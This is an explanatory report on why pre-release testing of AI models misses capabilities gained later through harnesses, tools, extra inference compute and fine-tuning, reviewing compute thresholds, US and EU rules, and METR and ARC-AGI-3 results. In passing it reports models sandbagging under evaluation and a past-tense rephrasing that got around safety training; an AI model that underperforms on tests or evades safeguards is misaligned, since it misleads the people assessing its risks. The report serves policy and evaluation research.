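# Regulating AI models as fixed products when their capabilities grow after release

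## What a released model is, and what can change after release

A general-purpose AI model is software that a developer trains on large amounts of text, images and other data, and that people can use for many tasks, from translating a letter to fixing a computer program. Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have written rules for the most capable of these models, because the same abilities might help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Many of these rules follow a pattern from product safety, in which the developer tests the model before release and duties then apply to the version it tested.

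That pattern suits a product that doesn't change after it is tested. The file at the core of an AI model can remain identical for years, but people can get much more done with it by connecting it to tools, letting it compute for longer, training it a little further or finding a better way to phrase the task. Whether a test at release remains adequate depends on what the developer released and how much of it the test covered.

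### The weights and what surrounds them

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to improve the model's outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model, adjusting the weights again by training it on a smaller set of material, such as a collection of X-ray images, or by rewarding it for good answers.

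At some point the developer saves a version of the model, called a snapshot or checkpoint, and releases it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives every release since its 4.6 generation an identifier that maps to one snapshot. It does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and a new version gets a new identifier. For some earlier models, Anthropic also offered aliases, short names that point to the most recent snapshot in a series, so a customer using the same alias could get different weights from one month to the next.

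People use a model's weights only as part of a larger system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The distinction matters in law because the EU's AI Act puts separate duties on providers of models and providers of systems. Yet Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no agreed boundary between the two. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture, which is the exact specification of how to calculate with them. A system would then be one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and whatever else the builder has connected.

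Sun and colleagues then sort the usual parts of an AI system by whether they belong to the model. The weights do, and so do adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that some kinds of fine-tuning produce and attach to the original. The system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation) does not. Neither does a database from which the system fetches documents, or the "temperature" setting, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. Filters that screen inputs or outputs may or may not belong, depending on whether they contain trained parameters. The test is based on a description of models by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many laws copy. In that description, the parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment", so the definition excludes most of what changes after release.

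### One set of weights in two systems

Suppose someone uses one Claude snapshot to repair a program that fails its tests. In a chat window, the person pastes in the code and the error message, and the model produces text, perhaps a corrected function with an explanation. The model cannot test the correction, so the person copies the function into the program, runs the tests, gets a new error and pastes that in too.

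The same snapshot can also run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands to their computer. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. The software around the model that makes this possible is called its scaffold, or harness, and it works in a loop. The model produces a request to run a command, and the harness runs it on the user's machine and adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next output. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the likely steps in fixing broken code: running the test suite, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, reading and editing them, and running the tests again. A difficult job may take dozens of steps.

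The harness also supplies memory. Each Claude Code session starts without the previous conversation, but the harness loads the user's instruction file for the project and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of a file of notes from earlier sessions. A lesson noted while debugging on Monday is therefore available on Tuesday, although the model's weights have not changed.

Raschka writes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that coding agents can feel significantly more capable than the same models in a plain chat window. This is an impression rather than a measurement. The chat window also involves a loop, but a person runs it. The harness removes that person's labour, which makes fifty attempts as easy as one. It also adds something new, because few people would have the patience or skill to carry fifty error messages back and forth.

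Running a trained model is called inference, and users can also vary the computation it uses, called inference compute. Many recent models produce a long series of intermediate steps before the answer, and more steps often improve the answer to a hard problem. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-5.6 came with a "max" level of reasoning effort, a Pro mode and a trial feature that lets several agents work together. Customers previously ordered Pro as a separate model, GPT-5 Pro, which had its own dated snapshot name. OpenAI is now retiring that model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends replacing it with the standard GPT-5.6 Sol with one setting switched to "pro".

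All this complicates elicitation, in which testers try to get a model to show the most it can do. They must choose prompts, tools, a harness and a computing budget, and the score they report measures that whole combination. *AI as systems not just models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that an ability such as mathematics is not a property of the underlying model at all. This seems too strong. A weak model still programs poorly in an excellent harness, so the weights must limit what any system built around them can achieve. Testers can learn about that limit only by building such systems and measuring how well they perform.

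Who can build on a released model depends on who has its weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer decides which settings are available and can remove them. OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in steps, and from January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them. Its safeguards are also easier to remove than those of a closed model.

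### Four claims inside one assumption

Someone who relies on a single test at release assumes that the test establishes what the model can do for as long as it is in use. This may be called the fixed-artifact assumption, and it consists of four claims that can fail separately.

1. Once the weights are final, so is what the model can do.
2. A test shows what the model can do.
3. The thing people use is the thing the testers tested.
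4. After release, nobody has anything further to decide.

The claim about final weights has a reasonable basis. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "model-level governance" for measures based on a model's capability profile. They write that these measures rest on the belief that training compute and data largely determine this profile. That was a fair approximation for years, since larger training runs produced better models with some regularity. It has become less accurate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after the main training and from extra computation at the time of use. The repair of the failing program is a small example, since the same snapshot can check its corrections in one system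 but not in the other.

A test could still mislead even if nothing around the model ever changed. The same survey describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour afterwards. Among the causes it gives are that many benchmarks do not measure the skill they claim to measure, that models in some experiments have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere (researchers call this sandbagging), and that no set of tests covers every use. In one case, putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training. Scores before release can also be too high, and they often overstate how useful a system will be in ordinary work, where tasks are messier than exam questions. For a rule about dangerous abilities, however, a score that is too low is the more serious mistake, and a model that falls short of its benchmarks in office work may still be more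 capable at something else than its safety tests indicated.

Whether people use what the testers tested depends more on the system than on the model, and developers' own documentation reflects this. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, and that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, as the products came to include more than bare models. But a system card describes the system at the time of the card, and the harness has its own version history. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier reviews most of the agent's actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so that the agent no longer stops to ask the user. Before version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions started in this mode only for subscribers to certain plans. From that version on, it is the built-in starting mode for such sessions generally.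 A routine software update thus changed how much an agent does without asking, and no model identifier had to change.

The claim that nothing remains to decide after release does not follow from the other three. Even if an ability never grew and the test measured all of it, the model might become cheaper, criminals might start using it, or defences against it might improve, and any of these could justify a different decision. A developer can still withdraw a closed model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster where safety requires it. It plans to retire the original GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, on December 11, 2026. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so release is the last moment at which the developer can decide on a recall, even though the need for one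 may arise later.

### Gain, discovery and access

A year after a model's release, a news report might say that the model "can now" find serious flaws in banking software, although its release tests showed no such ability. "Can now" could refer to any of three different events.

Somebody may have built a new harness or connected a new tool after the test, creating a system with a capability that no earlier system had. The sensible response is to assess the new combination, since people who use the same weights in a chat window are no more dangerous than before. The model's developer may be badly placed to do this because it may never have seen the harness.

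Alternatively, the ability may have been there on release day and the testers missed it. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the large community of people who study prompting frequently produces techniques that improve the performance of existing models. In this case, the release assessment was wrong from the start. Someone has to correct it and should also recheck every other model that went through the same tests, because they may have missed the ability there too. The danger also existed before the news report, since anyone who found the technique earlier could have kept quiet about it.

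The remaining possibility is that more people got access to the model, while its ability and what people knew about it stayed the same. This can happen because the price fell, the developer published the weights, or someone worked out how to disable a safeguard. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that access tends to widen in any case, because progress in hardware and software lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Repeating the release test would be pointless because the score would be the same. A new review should instead examine who can use the model, under which safeguards, and how well the likely targets can protect themselves. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, also separated ability from access when it defined "dual-use" models as those that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks.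 A model meets that definition even if its safeguards are meant to keep users from the dangerous ability.

Gains and discoveries can be hard to tell apart. A clever prompt, for example, could count as a new component or as new knowledge. Sun and colleagues define the system prompt as separate from the model, so a better one changes how the system behaves without changing the model. Yet any tester could have typed the same words on release day. A workable rule is to ask whether testers could have got the result at release with the tools, data and money within their reach. Under this rule, a prompting trick is a discovery and a newly invented tool is a gain, but a harness that a good programmer could have written in an afternoon is harder to classify.

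In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write sexual content and that their app only exposed this ability, which this report would call a change in access. The prosecution pointed to the system prompts they had modified, how they had configured the safety constraints, and how they had designed the conversations. The court agreed that these choices had led the model to produce the content. Sun and colleagues, who discuss the case, reach the same conclusion from their own definitions, under which the developers had changed the system's behaviour without modifying the model.

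### A map of the gains

Goemans and colleagues, who want rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud computing as well as models, call improvements that do not come from a better base model "non-model gains". They sort these gains by what someone adds, into three kinds that exist today and three that may matter more later. The examples in the right-hand column continue with the coding agent.

| Gain | What brings it about | With the coding agent |
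|---|---|---|
| Inference | More computation for each task | The same snapshot works through more steps, or tries several repairs in parallel |
| Systems | Tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts, fine-tuning for a narrow use | A company adds a terminal, a test suite and a memory file |
| Assets | Data, hardware or expertise that the developer and testers lack | A government agency connects its secret list of software flaws |
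| Embodiment (later) | Sensors and motors | The model's outputs steer a robot |
| Continual learning (later) | Weights that go on changing in use | Each week's repairs alter the weights themselves |
| Diffusion (later) | Very many systems that interact | Thousands of agents edit programs that depend on one another |

These kinds of gain combine in practice. An agent that looks for security flaws needs a harness to run programs and a great deal of inference compute to examine many of them. Researchers compare different gains by estimating how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Assets are the hardest kind for outsiders to assess, because only the few people who hold the secret data could measure their effect.

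Some "non-model" gains involve changes to the model's weights. Fine-tuning already changes them. Continual learning would too, by definition, though Goemans and colleagues note that current language models are largely static, partly because a network that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. They class fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, along with tools and scaffolds, whereas Sun and colleagues count even a small adapter as part of the model. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code has therefore made a non-model gain by the first definition and altered the model by the second.

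## Rules built around a test at release

The researchers who drew up the first detailed rules for advanced AI knew that a model could gain abilities after release, and they listed several ways this could happen. They still made the test before release the main checkpoint, and the laws and orders of the next year or so mostly did the same. The usual procedure first identifies the largest models by their training compute, the amount of computation used to train them. The developer, or an outsider with its permission, tests those models for dangerous abilities. Someone then decides whether and how to release the model, or at least reports the test results to the government.

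### Why regulators started from the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the fullest case for this approach. The white paper had 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It dealt with "frontier" models, general-purpose models that might threaten public safety on a large scale, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Many AI rules proposed at the time covered particular sectors, such as policing or power grids, so they would not reach a terrorist working outside those sectors. Developers were much easier to find, because creating a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 and only a handful of companies could do it. Running a finished model cost far less, so a vast number of people could misuse one.

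Timing also favored a test at release. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. A regulator who wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation has to act before the weights spread, while there is one developer to deal with and usually one version to examine.

Regulators could use training compute to decide which models to examine. Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. Developers plan this number carefully because they have to pay for the computation, so both they and the regulator can know before training begins whether a model will cross a given threshold, even though nobody can measure the model's abilities yet. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26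 zeros) as a possible threshold. That much computation would have cost close to $100 million or more at 2023 prices, so a company above the threshold could probably afford to comply, and universities and small firms would fall below it.

It is less clear whether compute also indicates danger. As developers train models with more compute, error on the training task, such as predicting the next word, falls predictably. Particular abilities are harder to predict, and some, such as unscrambling words, have seemed to appear suddenly. Critics reply that these jumps result from scoring that accepts only exact answers, and that giving partial credit would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues answer that exact success is often what matters, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't, and that nobody knows beforehand which kind of partial credit would predict it. On either view,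 regulators can use compute to choose which models to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

They also saw that a compute threshold could fail. As algorithms improve, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold, so they suggested lowering it by a formula, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Someone could also download an open-weight model trained with just under the threshold amount and train it further until it exceeds the threshold. They therefore proposed some minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of that amount. A threshold based on training compute also ignores the compute used when a model runs, which mattered less in 2023 than it does now.

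### What the first proposals contained

The tests came from a slightly earlier paper by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* described two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model can, for example, find and exploit software flaws, deceive people or help build a weapon. Alignment evaluations check whether it tends to use those abilities harmfully, even when nobody has asked it to. "Extreme" meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming somebody misused it or it misbehaved by itself.

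A bad result could lead a developer to pause training, change its methods, settle for a smaller model, or withhold or restrict the release. Most of these decisions stayed with the developer, but Shevlane and colleagues urged governments to require outside audits and to make clear in regulation that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed. They also thought a risky training run might one day need approval from an auditor or regulator.

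Anderljung and colleagues turned this into options for a legislature, ranging from voluntary certification, through an authority that can fine companies, to licences, which require a developer to get the government's permission before it acts. A licence for wide release would resemble the approval of a new drug. Because someone could steal a model's weights before release, a further licence for development might be necessary, which they compared to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States. They reserved licences for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

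Whatever the legal form, an assessment would place each model in one of four grades. A model in the lowest grade needs no extra restrictions because severe harm is very unlikely, "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". The second grade is for models whose tests reveal no severe risk but leave real doubt, perhaps because new fine-tuning methods might change that finding. The developer would keep the weights away from high-risk parties and watch for such methods for a period, say 12 months, after which the model could move down to the lowest grade. A model in the third grade has some severely dangerous uses, so the developer could release it only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning, and could not release a model in the highest grade.

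Neither paper relied on the fixed-artifact assumption. Anderljung and colleagues included a table of techniques for unlocking abilities after release: fine-tuning, telling a model to reason step by step, giving it tools such as a calculator or search engine, using a model to search for better prompts, and building models into larger programs. They argued that developers should follow publications on new techniques and monitor what customers build. Developers should also repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. If the risk has grown, a developer should be able to withdraw the model at short notice, so it should not publish the weights until that appears safe.

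Shevlane and colleagues wanted testers to examine models with and without added tools, and to test a released model again before it got access to new ones. They pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much step-by-step prompting improves performance. They also raised the possibility, which no release test could cover, that a model might later use other models as tools, including some that did not exist when it was tested.

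These ideas had about as much support as the release test itself. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98% agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before release, and 97% that they should keep evaluating models for dangerous abilities afterwards. But agreeing in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act. A test before release has a natural date and an obvious person to run it, while a later one happens only if somebody sets a schedule or notices that something has changed.

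### From proposals to orders and laws

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations until the Department of Commerce could set better conditions. It set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

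Companies above the line had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" on their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government's standards agency, NIST, had written guidance on such tests, companies had to hand over the results of any they had already run in a few areas, such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. The reporting rules gave no official the power to block a release and set no date or event that would require a company to test a model again. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

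California's legislature attempted a stricter rule in 2024 with SB 1047 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computation to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure before training such a model, and to assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers could not release a model if the risk was unreasonable.

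That rule banned certain releases but did not require developers to get a licence. The developer judged the risk itself and had until 30 days after release to send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The attorney general could sue if the developer broke the rules. The developer also had to send a new statement, with an assessment of possible harms, every year that the model stayed in public use. The bill extended several of these duties to altered copies of a model. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance annually.

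Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objects that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models may prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's rules did not depend on whether people use a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

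The complaint about size is partly right, and Anderljung and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They deliberately left narrow models out of their scheme because someone who builds a system to find toxic molecules can usually foresee the harm, so a more targeted law would fit better. This omission is a reason to pass a second law, but it doesn't show that the first was useless. The complaint about settings is weaker for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, since a person planning a biological attack can use an ordinary chat window.

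In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The provider must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the provider has to evaluate the model and reduce the risks, but it does not need the Commission's approval before release. The provider's duties continue while the model is on the market.

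The British and American governments also set up AI safety institutes, which test models by agreement with the developers. They don't need a compute threshold, but they depend on developers for access before release, and developers still decide what to do about the findings.

| Design | What triggers it | What is tested | What follows | Does the result expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues (proposal) | A model near or beyond the frontier | The model, with and without tools | The developer decides on training and release; law should require outside audits | Continuous review after release |
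| Anderljung and colleagues (proposal) | Possible dangerous abilities, with 10^26 operations as one way to identify them | The model, allowing for later enhancements | Release rules for each risk grade; a licence is one option | Light reassessment, for example every three months |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | The model, through red-team tests | Reports to the government; no licence | No set date, though reporting is ongoing |
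| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | The model and altered copies | No release at unreasonable risk; the developer judges; no licence | New statement every year |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations | The model | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction; no licence | No set date, but duties continue |
| UK and US institutes | The developer's agreement | Models the developer provides | Findings; no power to block release | No general rule |

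### Which warnings the later designs took up

Both American texts covered the possibility that a model would be modified. The 2023 order applied to models that exhibit dangerous performance or "could be easily modified to exhibit" it. This widened the group of models that companies had to report on, but it did not require testers to try any modifications. Under SB 1047, a developer had to describe in detail how its testing procedure assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. A tester following that rule in 2024 would have had to consider something like a coding agent, even if the developer planned to release only a chatbot.

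Both texts also allowed the compute threshold to change. The Department of Commerce was to update its conditions regularly, and a California agency would have reset the bill's thresholds every year from 2027. Neither text specified whether the thresholds should go up or down. The formula that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind would have lowered them as algorithms improved, but an agency with discretion could also raise them to ease the burden on industry.

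The proposal for regular reassessment fared worse. SB 1047 came closest, with its yearly statement and a yearly review of the safety protocol to account for changes in what the model could do. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested reassessment every three months. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but only the copies they controlled. Neither the order's reporting rules nor the bill required developers to follow the more specific advice to track new techniques and watch what customers build.

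California passed a law on frontier models, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold, the kind Newsom had worried about in his veto message.

The federal government has since tried a trigger other than training compute. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, orders classified tests of what models can do in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A small model built with very efficient algorithms could qualify, which removes one weakness of the older thresholds. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before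 they release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026).

The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The scheme also keeps the timing of earlier rules. Developers can ask the government to assess models "under development", but the order provides no second assessment if a new harness makes a released model better at cyberattacks.

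## How scaffolds and tools make the same model more capable

How much a new harness adds to a released model depends on what the old harness lacked. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that a plain model, which takes in text and returns text once, suits a question with a short answer but not a long job that involves several subtasks, trial and error, or stored notes.

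### One job, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager gives an agent a spreadsheet of forty suppliers and asks which of them have lost their safety certificates. The harness first assembles a text containing this goal, some standing instructions and a list of tools, with the format for calling each one. The model uses this text to produce a plan, which is to read the spreadsheet, find the public register of certificates and look up each supplier. It then produces a tool call, which is a line in the required format that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the file to open. The harness checks the format and then, as with the coding agent, runs the tool and adds the result to the text.

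The model may revise its plan in its next output, for instance if the register lists companies by number and the agent has to find forty numbers before it can look anything up. The loop continues until the model marks an answer as final or the harness ends the run because the budget has run out.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, stress how many of these steps the designer of the harness controls. The designer chooses what text the model receives, what happens after a badly formed tool call, when to shorten the history and when to give up. Small choices can ruin a job, for example if the register returns a page of 100,000 words and a poorly designed harness pastes all of it in, which might push the original goal out of the model's input. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, met this problem when it adapted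 a publicly available agent for an experiment. The agent performed very poorly until METR added code to cut long outputs and end commands that never finished.

### What each part adds

The effect of memory is easiest to see in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, calibrated the games on people and found that people can solve all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

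OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells the interface that has these settings, so it has an interest in the result.

Tools let a system do things that it can't do with text alone. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a "zero day", a software flaw that the software's makers didn't know about, and Goemans and colleagues give it as their main example of a system that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. But adding tools doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80%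 to 100%.

A harness can also divide the work among several agents, often copies of one model with different instructions. In METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated action. A simpler design gives the main agent one helper that searches files. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming jobs, adding such a helper raised several models' scores by just over two percentage points.

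Choosing among many answers can improve a model's results even without agents. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked one. A model with 6 billion weights did better this way than one with 175 billion that gave a single answer. Part of that gain comes from the extra computation needed to write 100 solutions.

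### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert both into training compute. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance with the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a plain model of the same family that performs equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is

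C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's gives a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It took about 1.5×10^22 operations to train, and it outscored GPT-3, which took about 3.1×10^23, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. In translation there was no gain (a ratio of 1), although one of the tools was a translator.

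Most of the enhancements studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The ranges below combine results from different tests, so they show how much the estimates vary but are not a ranking of the types.

| Type of enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, including search through stored text | 1 to more than 43 | 0.01% to 3.3% | 1 to 1.1 times |
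| Prompting | About 2 to more than 67 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | More than 10 in one programming test; no estimate for most | None | 80 to 100 times |
| Choosing among solutions | About 6 to more than 26 | 0.001% to 0.45% | 1 to 200 times |
| Better data for fine-tuning | About 5 to more than 3,900 | 0.04% to 10% | 1 time |

The scaffolding figure comes from an agent called LATS, which explores a tree of possible actions. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better at programming than GPT-4 given a few worked examples in its prompt, even though Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train. LATS searches up to eight levels deep, tries five options at each level and calls the model twice for every option, so it uses about 80 times as much computation as a single answer. That would be expensive for a company with millions of customers, but someone who needs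 to solve one problem could easily afford it.

These gains matter for rules that use a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 in the 2023 executive order and SB 1047. An enhancement with a gain of 5 gives

5 × 3×10^25 = 1.5×10^26

The enhanced model performs like one trained with enough compute to cross the threshold, but nobody has done a training run of that size. If fine-tuning took 1% of the original compute, counting it would raise the total only to 3.03×10^25 operations, still less than a third of the threshold. The model would already be above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but one trained with 3×10^24 operations could stay below it in the same way.

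This calculation holds only for the tasks on which the gain was 5. More training tends to improve a model at many things, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a model with an enhancement that gives a gain of 20 on a maths test as if it had been trained with twenty times the compute.

The estimates also have measurement problems. Researchers who propose an enhancement may pick tests on which it looks good. Some of the larger models in the comparisons had too little training data for their size, which made them easier to beat. When Davidson and colleagues checked step-by-step prompting on newer models, they found smaller gains. The ratio also becomes enormous wherever extra training barely helps. One way of calculating it gave 1,200,000 on a maths test for fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text combined with a vote among many answers. Davidson and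 colleagues call estimates of that size implausible.

The measure works worst for agents. A plain model can't browse the web or run a program, however much compute went into training it, so no value of C′ exists. One also can't simply multiply the gains of several enhancements, since two of them may correct the same mistakes. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to forecast how fast these gains would grow and concluded that the existing data were insufficient and new experiments were needed.

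### METR's experiment of 2024

In March 2024, METR ran an experiment to learn how much more capable an outsider might make a model after its developer had finished with it, since that affects how large a safety margin a test should leave. It built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first could only run commands and Python programs, and the second used OpenAI's own format for conversations and tool calls. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. The fourth also generated eight possible actions at each step and chose one with a "reward model", a version of the same model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings.

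The 195 tasks included repairing servers, setting up a small website, answering hard science questions and making rough numerical estimates. METR kept them out of its development work, so nobody had tuned the scaffolds to them. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and performance had levelled off by that point.

Before OpenAI fine-tuned it, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks in METR's simplest scaffold. OpenAI's June 2023 version reached 30% in the same scaffold. That improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's work on the scaffold then raised the June version from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a simple loop that alternates reasoning with actions), did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

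METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. But few of the tasks were close to anything dangerous. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on ordinary office and programming work, so there may have been more left to gain in areas it had neglected. METR also couldn't alter the weights and left many known techniques untried. It still expected substantial room for improvement.

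### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The largest recent effect was on ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, on games that ARC Prize does not fully publish. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, the two changes OpenAI had made for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

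| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | about $49,800 | about $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | about $38,200 | about $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | about $48,100 | about $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
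| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | about $37,300 | about $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. The better results were also cheaper. Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

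The adapter kept Astra's own work from being lost, but gave it no information about the games and no tool for solving them. The improvement is closer to discovering an existing capability than to adding a new one, since anyone with access to Astra could have used these features from the start. A release test run only in the Standard harness would have greatly underestimated what customers could do with the model on the day of release.

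ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions. This is a good reason for a leaderboard but a weak one for a safety test, because a person who intends harm has no reason to avoid the developer's recommended settings.

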